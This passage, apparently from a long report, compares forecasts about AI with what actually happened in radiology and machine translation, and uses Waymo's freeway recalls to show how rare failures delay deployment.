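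AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, yet only 11 fewer appeared over the following two years. Some of the other 65 would probably have shown up at a later screening, and finding them early may save lives. Others may have grown so slowly that they would never have caused harm. Of the 76, 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into the surrounding tissue. Sensitivity can't show how many of the cancers were harmless, because it rises when screening finds harmless cancers too. Sánchez (2026) notes in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis, the detection of these harmless cancers.

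The trial covered one country, one AI system, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists. It compared radiologists using AI with radiologists working without it, so it supports what Hinton wrote in 2025 much better than what he said in 2016. Jessie Gommers said the results did not support replacing staff, because at least one radiologist still read every mammogram.

### AI as the only reader

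Another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, came closer to testing the 2016 claim. Two radiologists and AI read the same mammograms, so the researchers could compare several combinations. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, while AI alone found 2% fewer, which was within the margin the researchers had set for equivalence. When the trial appeared in 2023, its senior author, Fredrik Strand, told the radiology news site AuntMinnie that AI could now "assist and replace radiologist reads for screening mammography."

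This is the strongest evidence for Hinton's capability forecast, and it came about two years after his first date and three years before his limit. But it showed that AI was equivalent to radiologists, not better, at one task with a yes-or-no answer. The comparison also depends on the test. According to the European recommendations in *ESR Essentials*, one AI system beat 61% of 101 radiologists in reading experiments, but AI did only about as well as the original readers on the usual mix of women in past screening programmes.

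Results from routine use are also favourable, though these studies did not assign women at random. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that in a German study of 463,094 women, screening with AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it. In Denmark's programme, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 while radiologists' reading workload fell by a third.

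AI works without a specialist in at least one related field. IDx-DR examines photographs of the back of the eye for damage from diabetes. Sánchez describes a trial of 900 people with diabetes in which an autonomous system of this kind detected 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of people without the disease. According to Mousa, IDx-DR's use requires that the patient be an adult with no earlier diagnosis of such damage, that the clinic take two photographs of a set quality, and that the software reject poor images and refer the patient to an eye specialist. Eye doctors normally handle photographs of the eye, so even this exception did not replace a radiologist.

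### How general models do on radiology tests

Most AI imaging products detect a single problem in a single type of scan, but a radiologist has to notice any problem, including ones nobody asked about. General AI models, which accept images along with text, might eventually do the same, so tests of them come closest to testing what Hinton implied.

In September 2025, *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* reported results on 50 difficult diagnostic cases. Radiologists got 83% right, trainees 45%, and the best model, GPT-5, 30%. Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro later scored as high as 57%, according to *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, in which the test's developers wrote that progress was faster than many of them had expected.

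The developers have since released a harder version with 200 cases, which also accounts for readers' confidence and allows the answer "I don't know." The Decoder reports that radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 and the best of 16 models scored 758, about three-quarters as much. On the older test, GPT-5 scored little more than a third as much as the radiologists. The two scales are not equivalent, but the gap seems to have narrowed a good deal within about a year.

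The remaining weakness is mostly in visual perception. *ABRA* (2026) tested whether AI agents could operate the software that radiologists use. When the researchers supplied the correct findings, all eight models scored between 0.84 and 1.00 at recording lesions. When the models had to find the lesions themselves, four scored zero and the best scored 0.25. Stronger models have come out since, so current scores may be higher.

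Chest X-rays are easier, because a question about a named finding tells the model what to look for. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), the majority answer of three radiologists was right on 76% of 80 questions, and their individual scores ranged from 59% to 81%. An open model was right on 69% of the questions it answered. As the title indicates, a model can sometimes give the right answer without using the X-ray, so its score may overstate how well it reads images.

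### Many products, partial use

Deployment has been fast if measured by products on sale. Lohr reported in 2025 that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved more than 1,000 medical AI applications, about three-quarters of them for radiology. A 2016 forecast that several hundred imaging products would be approved by 2025 would have been right. But approval counts measure what companies submitted and regulators accepted. Mousa notes that stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer account for about 60% of the models but only a minority of the scans that American radiologists read.

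Use lags well behind. Mousa cites a 2024 estimate that 48% of radiologists used AI at all, and a 2025 survey in which only 19% of those who had begun to try or deploy it reported a high degree of success. In 2026, Rishi Seth's *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk* still put the share of American radiologists using AI at roughly half. Seth may be repeating the older estimate, so the similarity doesn't prove that adoption has stalled. The share of scans read with AI must be much lower than the share of radiologists using it, because a radiologist who uses AI for one kind of scan counts as a user.

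The Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group with a 40-person AI team in its radiology department, uses AI for many small jobs, such as sharpening images, looking for blood clots in scans ordered for other reasons, and moving urgent cases up the list. One tool measures kidney volume, which saves a radiologist 15 to 30 minutes per examination. The radiologist who helped to design it told Lohr that she was comfortable letting AI take measurements but not draw her conclusions from an image. Few hospitals could build such tools themselves, so Mayo is probably ahead of most.

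Breast screening is the most likely place for AI to take over a reading. ScienceBlog reports that several Swedish and Danish programmes already use it, largely because they are short of radiologists, and that Norway, Australia and the United Kingdom are running trials. Elsewhere in radiology, the obstacles include tools that lose accuracy at new hospitals, malpractice insurers that are reluctant to cover autonomous reading, and the work of fitting each tool into a hospital's systems.

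John Halamka, who oversees Mayo's digital work, told Lohr in 2025 that in five years it would be malpractice not to use AI. His forecast concerns a legal standard of care, so widespread use of AI by 2030 would not be enough to make it true.

### Radiologists' jobs

Radiologists' pay and vacancies have risen, whereas both would have fallen if AI had made radiologists unnecessary. *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites an estimate by the economist Christoph Herpfer that the number of active radiologists in the United States grew by about 10% in ten years. In May 2026 employers were advertising 7,469 posts, 1,470 of which had been open for more than 60 days. Radiologists' average pay in 2025 was $571,000, up 9% in a year. Mousa gives $520,000, probably for the previous year, which is more than 48% above the 2015 average. American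 consumer prices rose by about a third over the same decade.

Residency programmes, which train doctors as specialists, offered a record 1,208 places in radiology in 2025, 4% more than the year before. The Mayo Clinic now has more than 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016.

These figures rule out the decline that Hinton's advice assumed, but AI may still have affected employment. Demand would have risen anyway because the population aged, more people had health insurance, and scans became faster. The caseload grew by 25% between 2018 and early 2025. Hospitals might have hired even more radiologists without AI, and faster reading may also have led doctors to order more scans.

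Radiology training in the United States often lasts five or six years, so if programmes had followed Hinton's advice and admitted nobody from 2017 on, hardly any new radiologists would have qualified since about 2023. The country would have several thousand fewer radiologists in a field that already has thousands of vacancies. Hinton argued that there were already plenty of radiologists, but stopping training too early does damage that takes years to undo, while training a few classes too many does much less harm. His advice was therefore reasonable only if his forecast was almost certain, and he had allowed that it could be off by five years.

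Hinton's forecast may also have affected the supply of radiologists. A physician who was at college in 2016 wrote in The New Republic that Hinton's words had consequences and that articles about the end of radiology were common in the late 2010s. The record number of training places suggests that hospitals did not share this pessimism, but it doesn't show how many students chose another specialty.

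Economists made a better forecast soon afterwards. In their book *Prediction Machines*, Gans and his co-authors expected people to keep at least five roles in medical imaging in the short and medium term. These were choosing which image to take, using live images during procedures, interpreting the machine's output, training machines on new technologies, and overruling the machine when they had information it lacked. They left open whether radiologists or other specialists would fill these roles. Gans says he found Hinton's argument compelling when he heard it, and attributes the difference between the forecasts to having researched what radiologists do.

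### The dispute of 2026

In March 2026, hospital executives revived the forecast that AI would replace radiologists, this time as a claim about the present. Mitchell Katz, who runs NYC Health + Hospitals, the largest public hospital system in the United States, told a panel on 25 March that his hospitals could replace "a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment" if they were ready to take on the regulatory challenge. Radiology Business' *CEO of America’s largest public hospital system says he’s ready to replace* describes his proposal, in which AI would read the images first and radiologists would check only those it marked as abnormal. Katz expected major savings and wider access to breast screening. Sandra Scott, who runs a small Brooklyn hospital with tight finances, called the idea a game-changer.

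David Lubarsky, who heads the Westchester Medical Center network, said that for women not at high risk, a negative result from his system's AI is wrong only about 3 times in 10,000. That figure is less impressive than it sounds because cancer is rare among screened women. In the double-reading group of the MASAI trial, doctors found cancer in about 67 women per 10,000, either at screening or during follow-up, so a test that cleared everyone would have been wrong only 67 times in 10,000. Among the women whom two Swedish radiologists cleared, about 18 per 10,000 later had an interval cancer. If Lubarsky's AI really missed only 3, that would be about one-sixth as many as two radiologists missed. He more likely counted misses differently, perhaps without following the women for two years.

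The Swedish trials also support Katz's plan less than they seem to, because American hospitals normally have one radiologist read each mammogram and so have no second reading to save. Even with AI, the women in MASAI received an average of 1.15 readings each, more than the American norm. Removing the only human reader is closer to the AI-alone comparison in ScreenTrustCAD, but that comparison covered only mammograms, and Katz had also mentioned X-rays.

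Radiologists objected strongly. Mohammed Suhail, a radiologist in San Diego, told Radiology Business that AI-only reading "would immediately result in patient harm and death." Given the ScreenTrustCAD results, that prediction is too sweeping for mammograms, but it is easier to defend for scans that can show dozens of different problems. Doctors Council (2026), the union representing doctors in Katz's hospitals, said it was deeply disappointed and would ask him to clarify his remarks.

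Jack Brunner, who directs radiology for Los Angeles County's health department, questioned how much replacing radiology staff with AI would save. In an April talk reported in AuntMinnie's *ARRS*, he said these staff accounted for less than 1% of the department's $9.2 billion budget. Replacing all of them would save less than $92 million, while the department expects a $1.2 billion deficit within four years. His argument weakens the financial case for replacement, but it doesn't address whether AI can read the scans or account for the benefit to hospitals that can't find enough radiologists.

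Everyone in the dispute had something at stake. The executives want lower costs, the radiologists want to keep their work, and Seth, who also wrote a reply to Katz, works for Rad AI, which sells tools to radiologists. He argued that without a radiologist, nobody would clearly be responsible for a missed diagnosis. But he thought AI would very likely be able to read scans on its own eventually, after wider testing and with clear regulation and liability rules. He and Katz disagree mainly about whether that time has come, and Seth didn't say when it would.

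## What was forecast for machine translation, and what happened?

Machine translation is a test case for deployment forecasts because it faces little regulation and needs almost no integration. Anyone with a browser can use it to read a foreign web page, whereas a hospital that wants AI to read scans alone has to satisfy regulators and insurers and connect the software to its own systems. If regulation and integration explain most of the delay elsewhere, people should have started using translation software about as soon as it was good enough for them. Casual readers did, but the effect on translators' jobs took much longer to appear and is still hard to measure.

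### Three to five years

On 7 January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University showed reporters in New York a computer that translated Russian sentences into English. The historian John Hutchins describes a system with 250 words, six grammar rules and just over 60 sentences in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*, but gives the number of sentences as 49 in *Machine translation over fifty years* (2001).

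The dictionary gave each Russian word, or part of a word, one or two English equivalents and a few numerical codes. The stem *ugl-*, for example, can mean "coal" or "angle". Its code made the program check the entry for the next word or part of a word for the number 221 or 222. In a sentence about the size of an angle, that entry carried 222, so the program chose the second meaning. The chemistry sentences followed a few interlocking patterns, and the team could have added more of the same type. Most of the other sentences relied on dictionary entries that served only one sentence. The set had no negatives, questions or subordinate clauses.

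Leon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, told the Christian Science Monitor that electronic translation in important areas of several languages might well be achieved "five, perhaps three, years hence." Cuthbert Hurd told the New York Times that IBM would design a machine especially for translation, which should be ready in three to five years.

Neither man was an independent forecaster. Dostert went to the first conference on machine translation, in 1952, as a sceptic and left arguing that the field needed a public demonstration to attract money. The demonstration led American agencies to begin funding research on a large scale.

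How far off Dostert was depends on how one reads "several languages". If one rough Russian–English system is enough, he was about four years early, because the later of his two dates was 1959 and Euratom, the European nuclear agency, installed Georgetown's system in 1963. If the test is instead the European Commission's use of Systran for its own documents, which began in 1976, he was 17 years early.

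Others in the field expected less than Dostert, according to Schwartz's *The History and Promise of Machine Translation*. In 1949 Warren Weaver, whose memorandum started American research on machine translation, thought perfect translation was almost surely unattainable but expected that machines could produce technical translations with a limited share of errors. Erwin Reifler of the University of Washington argued in 1952 that any machine translation meant for publication would need a post-editor, a person who corrects the machine's draft. Neither man gave dates, so nobody can calculate their timing errors, but they described the next sixty years much better than Dostert did.

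### "No immediate or predictable prospect"

By 1960 some researchers had become pessimistic. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, the first person to work full-time on machine translation, argued that fully automatic translation of human quality was impossible in principle. His example was "The box was in the pen." A reader knows the pen must be an enclosure because boxes don't fit inside writing pens, but Bar-Hillel thought no program could use such knowledge without a vast encyclopedia. Today's language models resolve such sentences easily because they have learned the relevant facts from large amounts of text.

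In 1964 the American agencies funding machine translation research set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC). Its 1966 report concluded that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation." Hutchins (1996) reviews the evidence for that conclusion in *ALPAC*. The committee considered only the US government's need for translations from Russian, and found no shortage of translators. One government service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 in an average month. The Air Force's machine translations took 109 days to deliver, mainly because of editing and production, while documents sent to outside contractors took at least 65. When 22 translators tried post-editing (correcting machine output), eight found it harder than ordinary translation, eight found it easier and six noticed no difference. The report's main text quoted at length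 one of the translators who were unhappy with post-editing.

ALPAC was right that the quality was poor, and Hutchins agrees that the results did not justify the money. But the committee defined machine translation as useful text produced without any human editing, so it counted every edited translation as a failure. Because people needed about twice as long to read raw machine output, it calculated that human translation was cheaper for a document with more than 20 readers. The same calculation makes machine translation cheaper for a document with only a few readers, but the committee paid little attention to this result. Translating such documents became the main use of machine translation once the public could get it free.

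Useful systems also appeared sooner than the wording suggested. The US Air Force installed Systran in 1970, four years after the report, and a Canadian system called Meteo was translating weather reports by 1976 (Hutchins, 2014, *The history of machine translation in a nutshell*).

The forecast also affected machine translation research itself. Hutchins wrote in his 1996 article that the report ended substantial American funding for some twenty years, and in his 2001 history that it virtually ended American research for over a decade. He also warns against exaggerating its effect. Georgetown's project had received no money since 1963, two American universities continued into the 1970s, and work went on in Canada, France and Germany. Still, a forecast that leads sponsors to withdraw helps bring about part of what it predicts, just as Dostert's forecast had brought in money that his results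 could not yet justify. ALPAC put the total spent by 1966 at $20 million, but Hutchins thinks $12–13 million is closer because the committee had included computer equipment and unrelated linguistics.

### The survey and the claim of human parity

Researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues in 2016 gave a median date of 2024 for AI translating about as well as an untrained person fluent in both languages, for most kinds of text and most popular languages. They gave later dates for two harder milestones, 2026 for learning to translate speech in a new language from subtitled films alone and 2033 for translating a newly discovered language with the help of one bilingual document.

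A few months after the survey, Google began to replace its statistical translation system with a neural network, starting with Chinese to English. Google reported that the new system made 60% fewer errors on average in a test on simple, isolated sentences.

In March 2018, Microsoft researchers announced that their system had reached human parity in translating news from Chinese to English. By their definition, a system reached parity if the scores bilingual raters gave to its translations and to human translations did not differ by a statistically significant amount. The raters scored one sentence at a time.

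Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk replied later that year in "Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?" They asked professional translators to compare the same system's output with a human translation, in both single sentences and whole articles. When judging how well single sentences kept the meaning, the professionals preferred the machine in 50% of cases and the human in 41%, a difference that could be due to chance. With whole articles, they preferred the human in 52% of cases and the machine in 37%. A system that translates each sentence separately may give one company two different names or start referring to a woman as a man halfway through an article, errors that a reader of single sentences would not notice.

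Another weakness was that part of the Chinese test text had been translated from English, which tends to make a text easier to translate back into English. The organisers of the main yearly competition now use only texts written in the source language and supply them as whole documents.

Microsoft's result was correct under its test conditions, and a forecast of "parity on this test by 2018" would have been right. But the result did not show that machines could translate a newspaper as well as a professional translator.

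### The evaluations of 2024 to 2026

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a yearly competition in which bilingual annotators mark errors in translations without being told which are human. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) collected the rankings of the human translations that the organisers had commissioned. In 2022 and 2023 the human version came first in five of six language pairs. In 2024 it came first in none of the three pairs, ranking second of 15 for Japanese to Chinese and eighth of 15 for English to Spanish. For English to German, the two human versions came sixth and ninth of 19.

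Systems that beat paid translators in 2024 had presumably already reached the survey's main milestone, matching an untrained bilingual person, at least for those languages. The forecast was therefore about right or a few years too cautious, a smaller error than those the survey made on mathematics.

A machine that beats a commissioned translation can still be worse than the best human translator. Annotators marked at least one error in 19% to 87% of the human-translated segments, which are usually paragraphs, depending on the language pair. The highest rate was for Chinese to English in 2023, where the human version ranked twelfth of 16. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) reports that the top machines were more accurate than the human version but less fluent, and that the human version and the two best machines were about equal overall.

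The organisers responded by making the test harder. They used a model to pick out documents likely to be hard to translate, and chose more complex texts, such as opinion pieces for the English news (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). Human translations were in the leading group, meaning not clearly worse than the best, for six of 15 language pairs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best system overall.

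The table gives scores out of 100 for translation from English. The 2025 column shows the best system's score for each language. The 2026 column shows the average score of six strong systems, calculated from figures in *In the Blind* (2026), a participant's analysis of the scores that the 2026 organisers released.

| From English into | Best system, 2025 | Average of six strong systems, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
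| Bhojpuri | 94.5 | Not available |
| Serbian (Cyrillic) | 94.4 | Not available |
| Japanese | 91.4 | 88.5 |
| Ukrainian | 90.9 | 84.6 |
| Chinese (simplified) | 90.5 | 77.3 |
| Czech | 90.1 | Not available |
| Icelandic | 87.5 | 82.5 |
| Estonian | 84.9 | 80.3 |
| Russian | 84.8 | 81.6 |
| Italian | 82.1 | Not available |
| Egyptian Arabic | 82.0 | Not available |
| Maasai | 11.5 | Not available |
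| Thai | Not available | 84.3 |
| Armenian | Not available | 82.2 |
| Kazakh | Not available | 81.5 |
| Korean | Not available | 81.0 |
| Belarusian | Not available | 76.5 |
| German | Not available | 69.0 |

Small differences between languages mean little, because each language had its own annotators, and some are stricter than others. Machines probably don't really translate into Bhojpuri, a north Indian language with relatively little text online, better than into Italian. The 2026 scores for Chinese and German also come from few documents. But even the best system's translations into Maasai, which is spoken in Kenya and Tanzania, were close to useless, so a forecast about "translation" that doesn't specify the languages can be right for Japanese and wrong for Maasai.

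The lower scores in 2026 don't mean that the systems got worse, since the column averages six systems and the test had changed.

Human translators came out ahead again on the 2026 test, where the translations they made from scratch had the highest average score of the 44 entries that *In the Blind* compares. These translations covered only six of the 16 language pairs, and their lead was probably narrow. They averaged 83.7 on the passages where the participant compared them with its own entry, while Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged about 83 over a broader set.

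Much of the human advantage was in speech. Human translators scored about the same on spoken material (83.4) as on everything else (83.8), because they could listen to the recording when the transcript was garbled. Gemini averaged about 79 on spoken documents. The participant's entry, which a program had assembled from the output of several models, scored 80 on other material and 69 on speech. On software texts, that entry was indistinguishable from a human translator.

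### Free translation for the gist

Many people used machine translation well before it was good. The free web service Babelfish appeared in the late 1990s, and Google Translate followed in 2006. Hutchins wrote in his 2014 history that by then the public got machine translation almost exclusively from free online services. In April 2016 Google said its service had more than 500 million users and translated more than 100 billion words a day.

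Google reached those numbers with its old statistical system, a few months before it introduced its neural one and two years before the dispute over parity. A forecaster who assumed that mass use had to wait for human quality would have predicted it far too late. Readers who want the gist of a web page will accept many errors, and the service is free to try. Weaver described this use in 1955, when he wrote that the purpose of machine translation was to make the essential content of foreign documents available, without elegance.

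The volume also shows why free translation did not put most translators out of work. If a professional translates about 2,500 words a day, translating 100 billion words a day would take 40 million professionals. There have never been that many translators, so nearly all of those words must have been ones nobody would have paid a person to translate.

### Post-editing in the translation trade

Translation for publication developed as Reifler predicted, with a machine writing a draft and a translator correcting it. Hutchins found in 2014 that large companies and translation services used this method widely, and that translators' earlier hostility to it had faded.

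Human judges now rate post-edited translations close to ordinary human translation. In the 2026 evaluation, translations made from scratch had 0.30 major errors per segment and post-edited ones had 0.36. Post-edited translations ranked eighth overall if every segment counts equally and second if every document does, because a software document might contain 37 segments and a spoken one only one. Since the averaging method can change a ranking this much, it is risky to phrase forecasts as "AI will rank above human translators".

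Automatic scoring gave the opposite order. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) used a program to rank the same competition's entries. Post-edited translations had the best average rank, 1.3, while translations from scratch were in the middle of the table at 13.3. The developers could not tell whether the program had detected better translations or just scored polished text higher, and left the question to the human evaluation. Human judges put translation from scratch first, so the program's scores probably reflected polish. A translation agency that relied on such scores would conclude that post-editing was both cheaper and better.

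Translators' complaints about post-editing are mostly about the terms of the work. *Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation* (2025) describes platforms that impose badly paid post-editing jobs on translators without negotiation. It also describes a splitting market, with the cheaper end under threat and technology-related language jobs doing fairly well. *Locating Translation as a Craft in the Age of AI* (2026) adds that clients often treat the machine's draft as nearly finished, which leaves the translator to "fix" it and makes it easier to give the job to someone less skilled. Agencies had to reorganise the work to integrate machine translation, and translators bore much of the burden.

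### When errors are costly

Average quality is a poor guide to whether machine translation is safe to use where a single wrong sentence can hurt someone. In a 2019 study, Elaine Khoong and colleagues used Google Translate on the written discharge instructions of 100 emergency patients. It translated 92% of the 647 sentences accurately into Spanish and 81% into Chinese. About 2% of the Spanish sentences and 8% of the Chinese ones could have caused significant harm.

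Each patient had between six and seven sentences. If the harmful errors were spread at random, about 14% of Spanish-speaking patients and 40% of Chinese-speaking patients would have received at least one. Newer systems would certainly do better, but the calculation explains why a hospital might reject a 92% accurate tool that a tourist would be happy with, and why some rules require a person to review machine translations.

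Automatic checks can't yet replace that review. *In the Blind* reports that one model in the 2026 competition was given film dialogue to translate into Kazakh and produced fluent Russian. All three automatic quality measures that the participant used gave the Russian text the best score of any candidate. Automatic measures can also miss wrong names. Kim and colleagues replaced names in the reference translations that these measures use for comparison, for example changing a painting by Vicente Siso to one by Pablo Picasso. In 23% of cases, even the most robust measure scored a translation higher against the reference with the wrong name than against the original.

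### Translators' jobs and pay

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects employment ten years ahead for each occupation. It counted 63,600 interpreters and translators in 2012 and projected 46% growth, to about 92,900, by 2022. In 2023 it counted 78,300, or 23% more than in 2012. The occupation grew about half as much as projected, but Google Translate did not shrink it. The bureau now projects growth of only 2% from 2023 to 2033.

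Median pay rose 26%, from $45,430 in May 2012 to $57,090 in May 2023. Consumer prices rose by about 32%, so real pay fell by about 5%. Radiologists' pay, by contrast, rose faster than inflation over a similar period.

Totals can't show what would have happened without machine translation. Frey and Llanos-Paredes (2025) tried to estimate this in *Lost in translation* by comparing 695 local labour markets in the United States after 2010, when Google released its translation app. Translator employment was weaker in places where more people took up Google Translate. Adoption isn't random, since a town with many immigrants may have both more use of the app and more work for translators. The economists therefore repeated the analysis with an instrumental variable, a factor that affects use of the app but should not affect translators' jobs in any other way, and again found a negative effect. They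 also report lower demand for foreign-language skills in other occupations.

Mindplex's *AI Translation Revolution Crushes Language Jobs* (2025) reports the study's finding that a slight increase in Google Translate use was associated with a 0.71% reduction in translators' job growth, which added up to about 28,000 fewer positions. Adding those to the 78,300 jobs in 2023 gives about 106,000, well above even the bureau's optimistic projection for 2022. Either demand for translation would have grown faster than the government expected, or the estimate is too high.

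The estimated loss may be too high, because translators often work remotely for clients elsewhere. If an agency in one city loses business to an agency in another, a comparison of local markets shows a loss in the first city, even though the country as a whole has lost nothing. On the other hand, the official count combines translators, who write, with interpreters, who work with speech. Google Translate competes mainly with translators, so growing demand for interpreters in hospitals and courts could hide a decline among translators.

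Headcounts also don't show when freelancers keep working but earn less. In January 2024 the Society of Authors, a British trade union for writers, illustrators and literary translators, surveyed its members about generative AI. Of the translators who replied, 36% said they had lost work to it and 43% said it had reduced their income. People who have lost work are more likely to answer such a survey, so the true shares are probably lower. But the losses came soon after ChatGPT's release, whereas the number of American translators and interpreters had kept rising during the 17 years that Google Translate had been free.

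## How much delay comes from rare failures?

Translation software is free and faces little regulation, yet a hospital may refuse to rely on it because a small share of its translations could hurt someone. Self-driving cars and imaging software face the same obstacle. Rare failures hardly affect a benchmark score because the score is an average over test cases. The average also gives harmless and dangerous errors the same weight, and it doesn't show how long a system can work without a mistake.

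### From one step to a hundred

Most real work takes many steps. If a system gets each step right 99% of the time and its failures are independent, the chance that it completes 100 steps without a failure is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

| Failures per step | Chance of 100 steps without a failure | Chance of 1,000 steps without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 0.004% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 37% |
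| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 90% |

To finish a 100-step job 99% of the time, a system that gets 99% of steps right must fail a hundred times less often at each step. That improvement would raise a benchmark score by less than one point. The calculation is rough, because real failures often cluster and a good system can correct some of its mistakes.

Each tenfold cut in failures takes new engineering work. Engineers fix common failures first, since these turn up every day and provide plenty of examples. The next group is ten times rarer, so a test fleet has to drive ten times as far to encounter each one, and the causes have less in common. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving AI work from 2017 to 2022, calls this a "march of nines", from 90% reliability to 99%, 99.9% and so on. He told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that every nine takes the same amount of work, and that his team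 got through two or three in about five years, or roughly two years per nine.

METR's measurements of AI agents give a similar figure. Suppose an agent has a constant chance of failing in each hour of work, and the length of task it can complete half the time keeps doubling every seven months. To complete the same task 99% of the time, it needs a failure rate 69 times lower, which takes about six doublings, or three and a half years. Each additional nine of reliability (99.9%, then 99.99%) takes another 23 months. The match with Karpathy's figure is partly luck, since software tasks and driving have little in common, and the METR trend may now be faster. But both estimates suggest that a forecaster who sees a system succeed half the time should expect it to take years to become dependable.

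### Three divided by n

Developers also have to show that failures are rare, which can take longer than making them rare. If a system fails with probability p on each trial, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with a clean record, which is about 3/n when p is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If a system made no mistakes on a test the size of CheXNet's, with 420 X-rays, its true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.7%, or one X-ray in 140.

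*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. Dividing three by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance self-driving cars would have to cover without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are no deadlier than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to drive that far. Other statistical tests require much more driving.

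| What the developer wants to show | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than human drivers', after a record with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The cars' own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| A rate 20% lower than human drivers', with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 161 million |

Google's cars drove only about 1.3 million miles autonomously from 2009 to 2015, with trained operators on board. Even if no one had died over that distance, the cars' true death rate could have been about 200 times that of human drivers. Kalra and Paddock concluded that no developer could prove its cars safe by test-driving them before release, and recommended other test methods, pilot programmes and rules that regulators could revise as evidence came in.

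Ten years later, Waymo has almost reached their smallest figure, reporting 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Compared with human drivers on ordinary streets in the same areas, it reports 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone and 95% fewer that caused serious injury or death. It had about three of these serious crashes, where human drivers would have had 58. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports a smaller advantage from an independent study, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people over about 50 million miles. Austin was an exception, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026), although Waymo's own figures for the city show 84% fewer injury crashes.

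The injury result is solid because 271 million miles is far more than that comparison requires. The evidence on deaths is much weaker. The 275-million-mile requirement applies only if there are no deaths. One death would raise it to about 435 million miles, and two to about 578 million. Waymo doesn't publish deaths separately because it considers its mileage too small for a statistical test.

The miles also come from many versions of the software. Waymo pools them, arguing that most of the miles are recent and that safety researchers commonly group versions of a technology. Pooling is reasonable for judging the service's overall effect so far. But a new version can introduce a failure that the old one didn't have, so strictly its count starts again at zero. Quartz (2026) put the total at more than 220 million miles in March, so the fleet drives almost four million miles a week. A version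 used for two months would collect about 34 million miles. Even with no deaths, that would rule out only death rates more than about eight times the human rate. Waymo therefore relies on simulation and other tests to approve each release, and uses the crash record to check those methods afterwards.

Conditions also change. The published comparison covers five metropolitan areas with little snow and excludes freeways because Waymo has driven too few miles on them. Waymo opened in Denver in September, and in November its freeway service failed.

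### A closed lane in California

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025, five years after its first driverless service. In April and May 2026 its cars drove past ramp-closure signs and into construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo stopped using freeways in several cities in May. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes the recall of nearly 3,900 cars that followed in June. Freeway rides resumed at the end of July.

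The failure recurred within months. Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) counts eleven closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November. On 5 November three cars entered a construction closure on U.S. Route 101, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The next day another car used the shoulder to try to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. On 11 November the Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from California's freeways. ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) quotes the department's reason, an "imminent hazard to public safety" from repeated entries into zones where people were working. The department noted that the Route 101 incident had happened despite the earlier restrictions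 and corrections.

Waymo then stopped freeway driving everywhere. It had offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026). A second recall covers the whole fleet of 4,488 cars, and the only remedy for now is to keep them off freeways. Engineers were still working on a permanent remedy in late November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

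At the spring's pace, the fleet would have driven about 22 million miles during those 40 days, or roughly two million miles per incident. Most Americans drive less than a million miles in a lifetime. Waymo drives mostly on city streets, so the incident rate per freeway mile must be higher. None of the eleven incidents caused a collision or an injury, so they would not appear in a crash comparison even if Waymo included freeways in it. Software failures also repeat in a way that human mistakes don't, because every car runs much the same program. Three cars can enter the same closure, and one flaw can force Waymo to take the whole fleet off the freeway.

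Waymo will have difficulty proving that a new fix works. To show with 95% confidence that closed-lane incidents had become ten times rarer, it would need about 60 million miles without one, or 15 weeks of driving by the entire fleet. The relevant miles are on freeways, and Waymo can't collect them with passengers while its service stays off freeways. Such evidence matters because a fix may not work. Federal investigators are examining whether another software update failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights, since most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the update.

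Waymo had paused on its own in May, and in November it also stopped in states whose regulators had not ordered it to, so rare failures rather than the ban explain most of this delay.

### Another hospital's scanner

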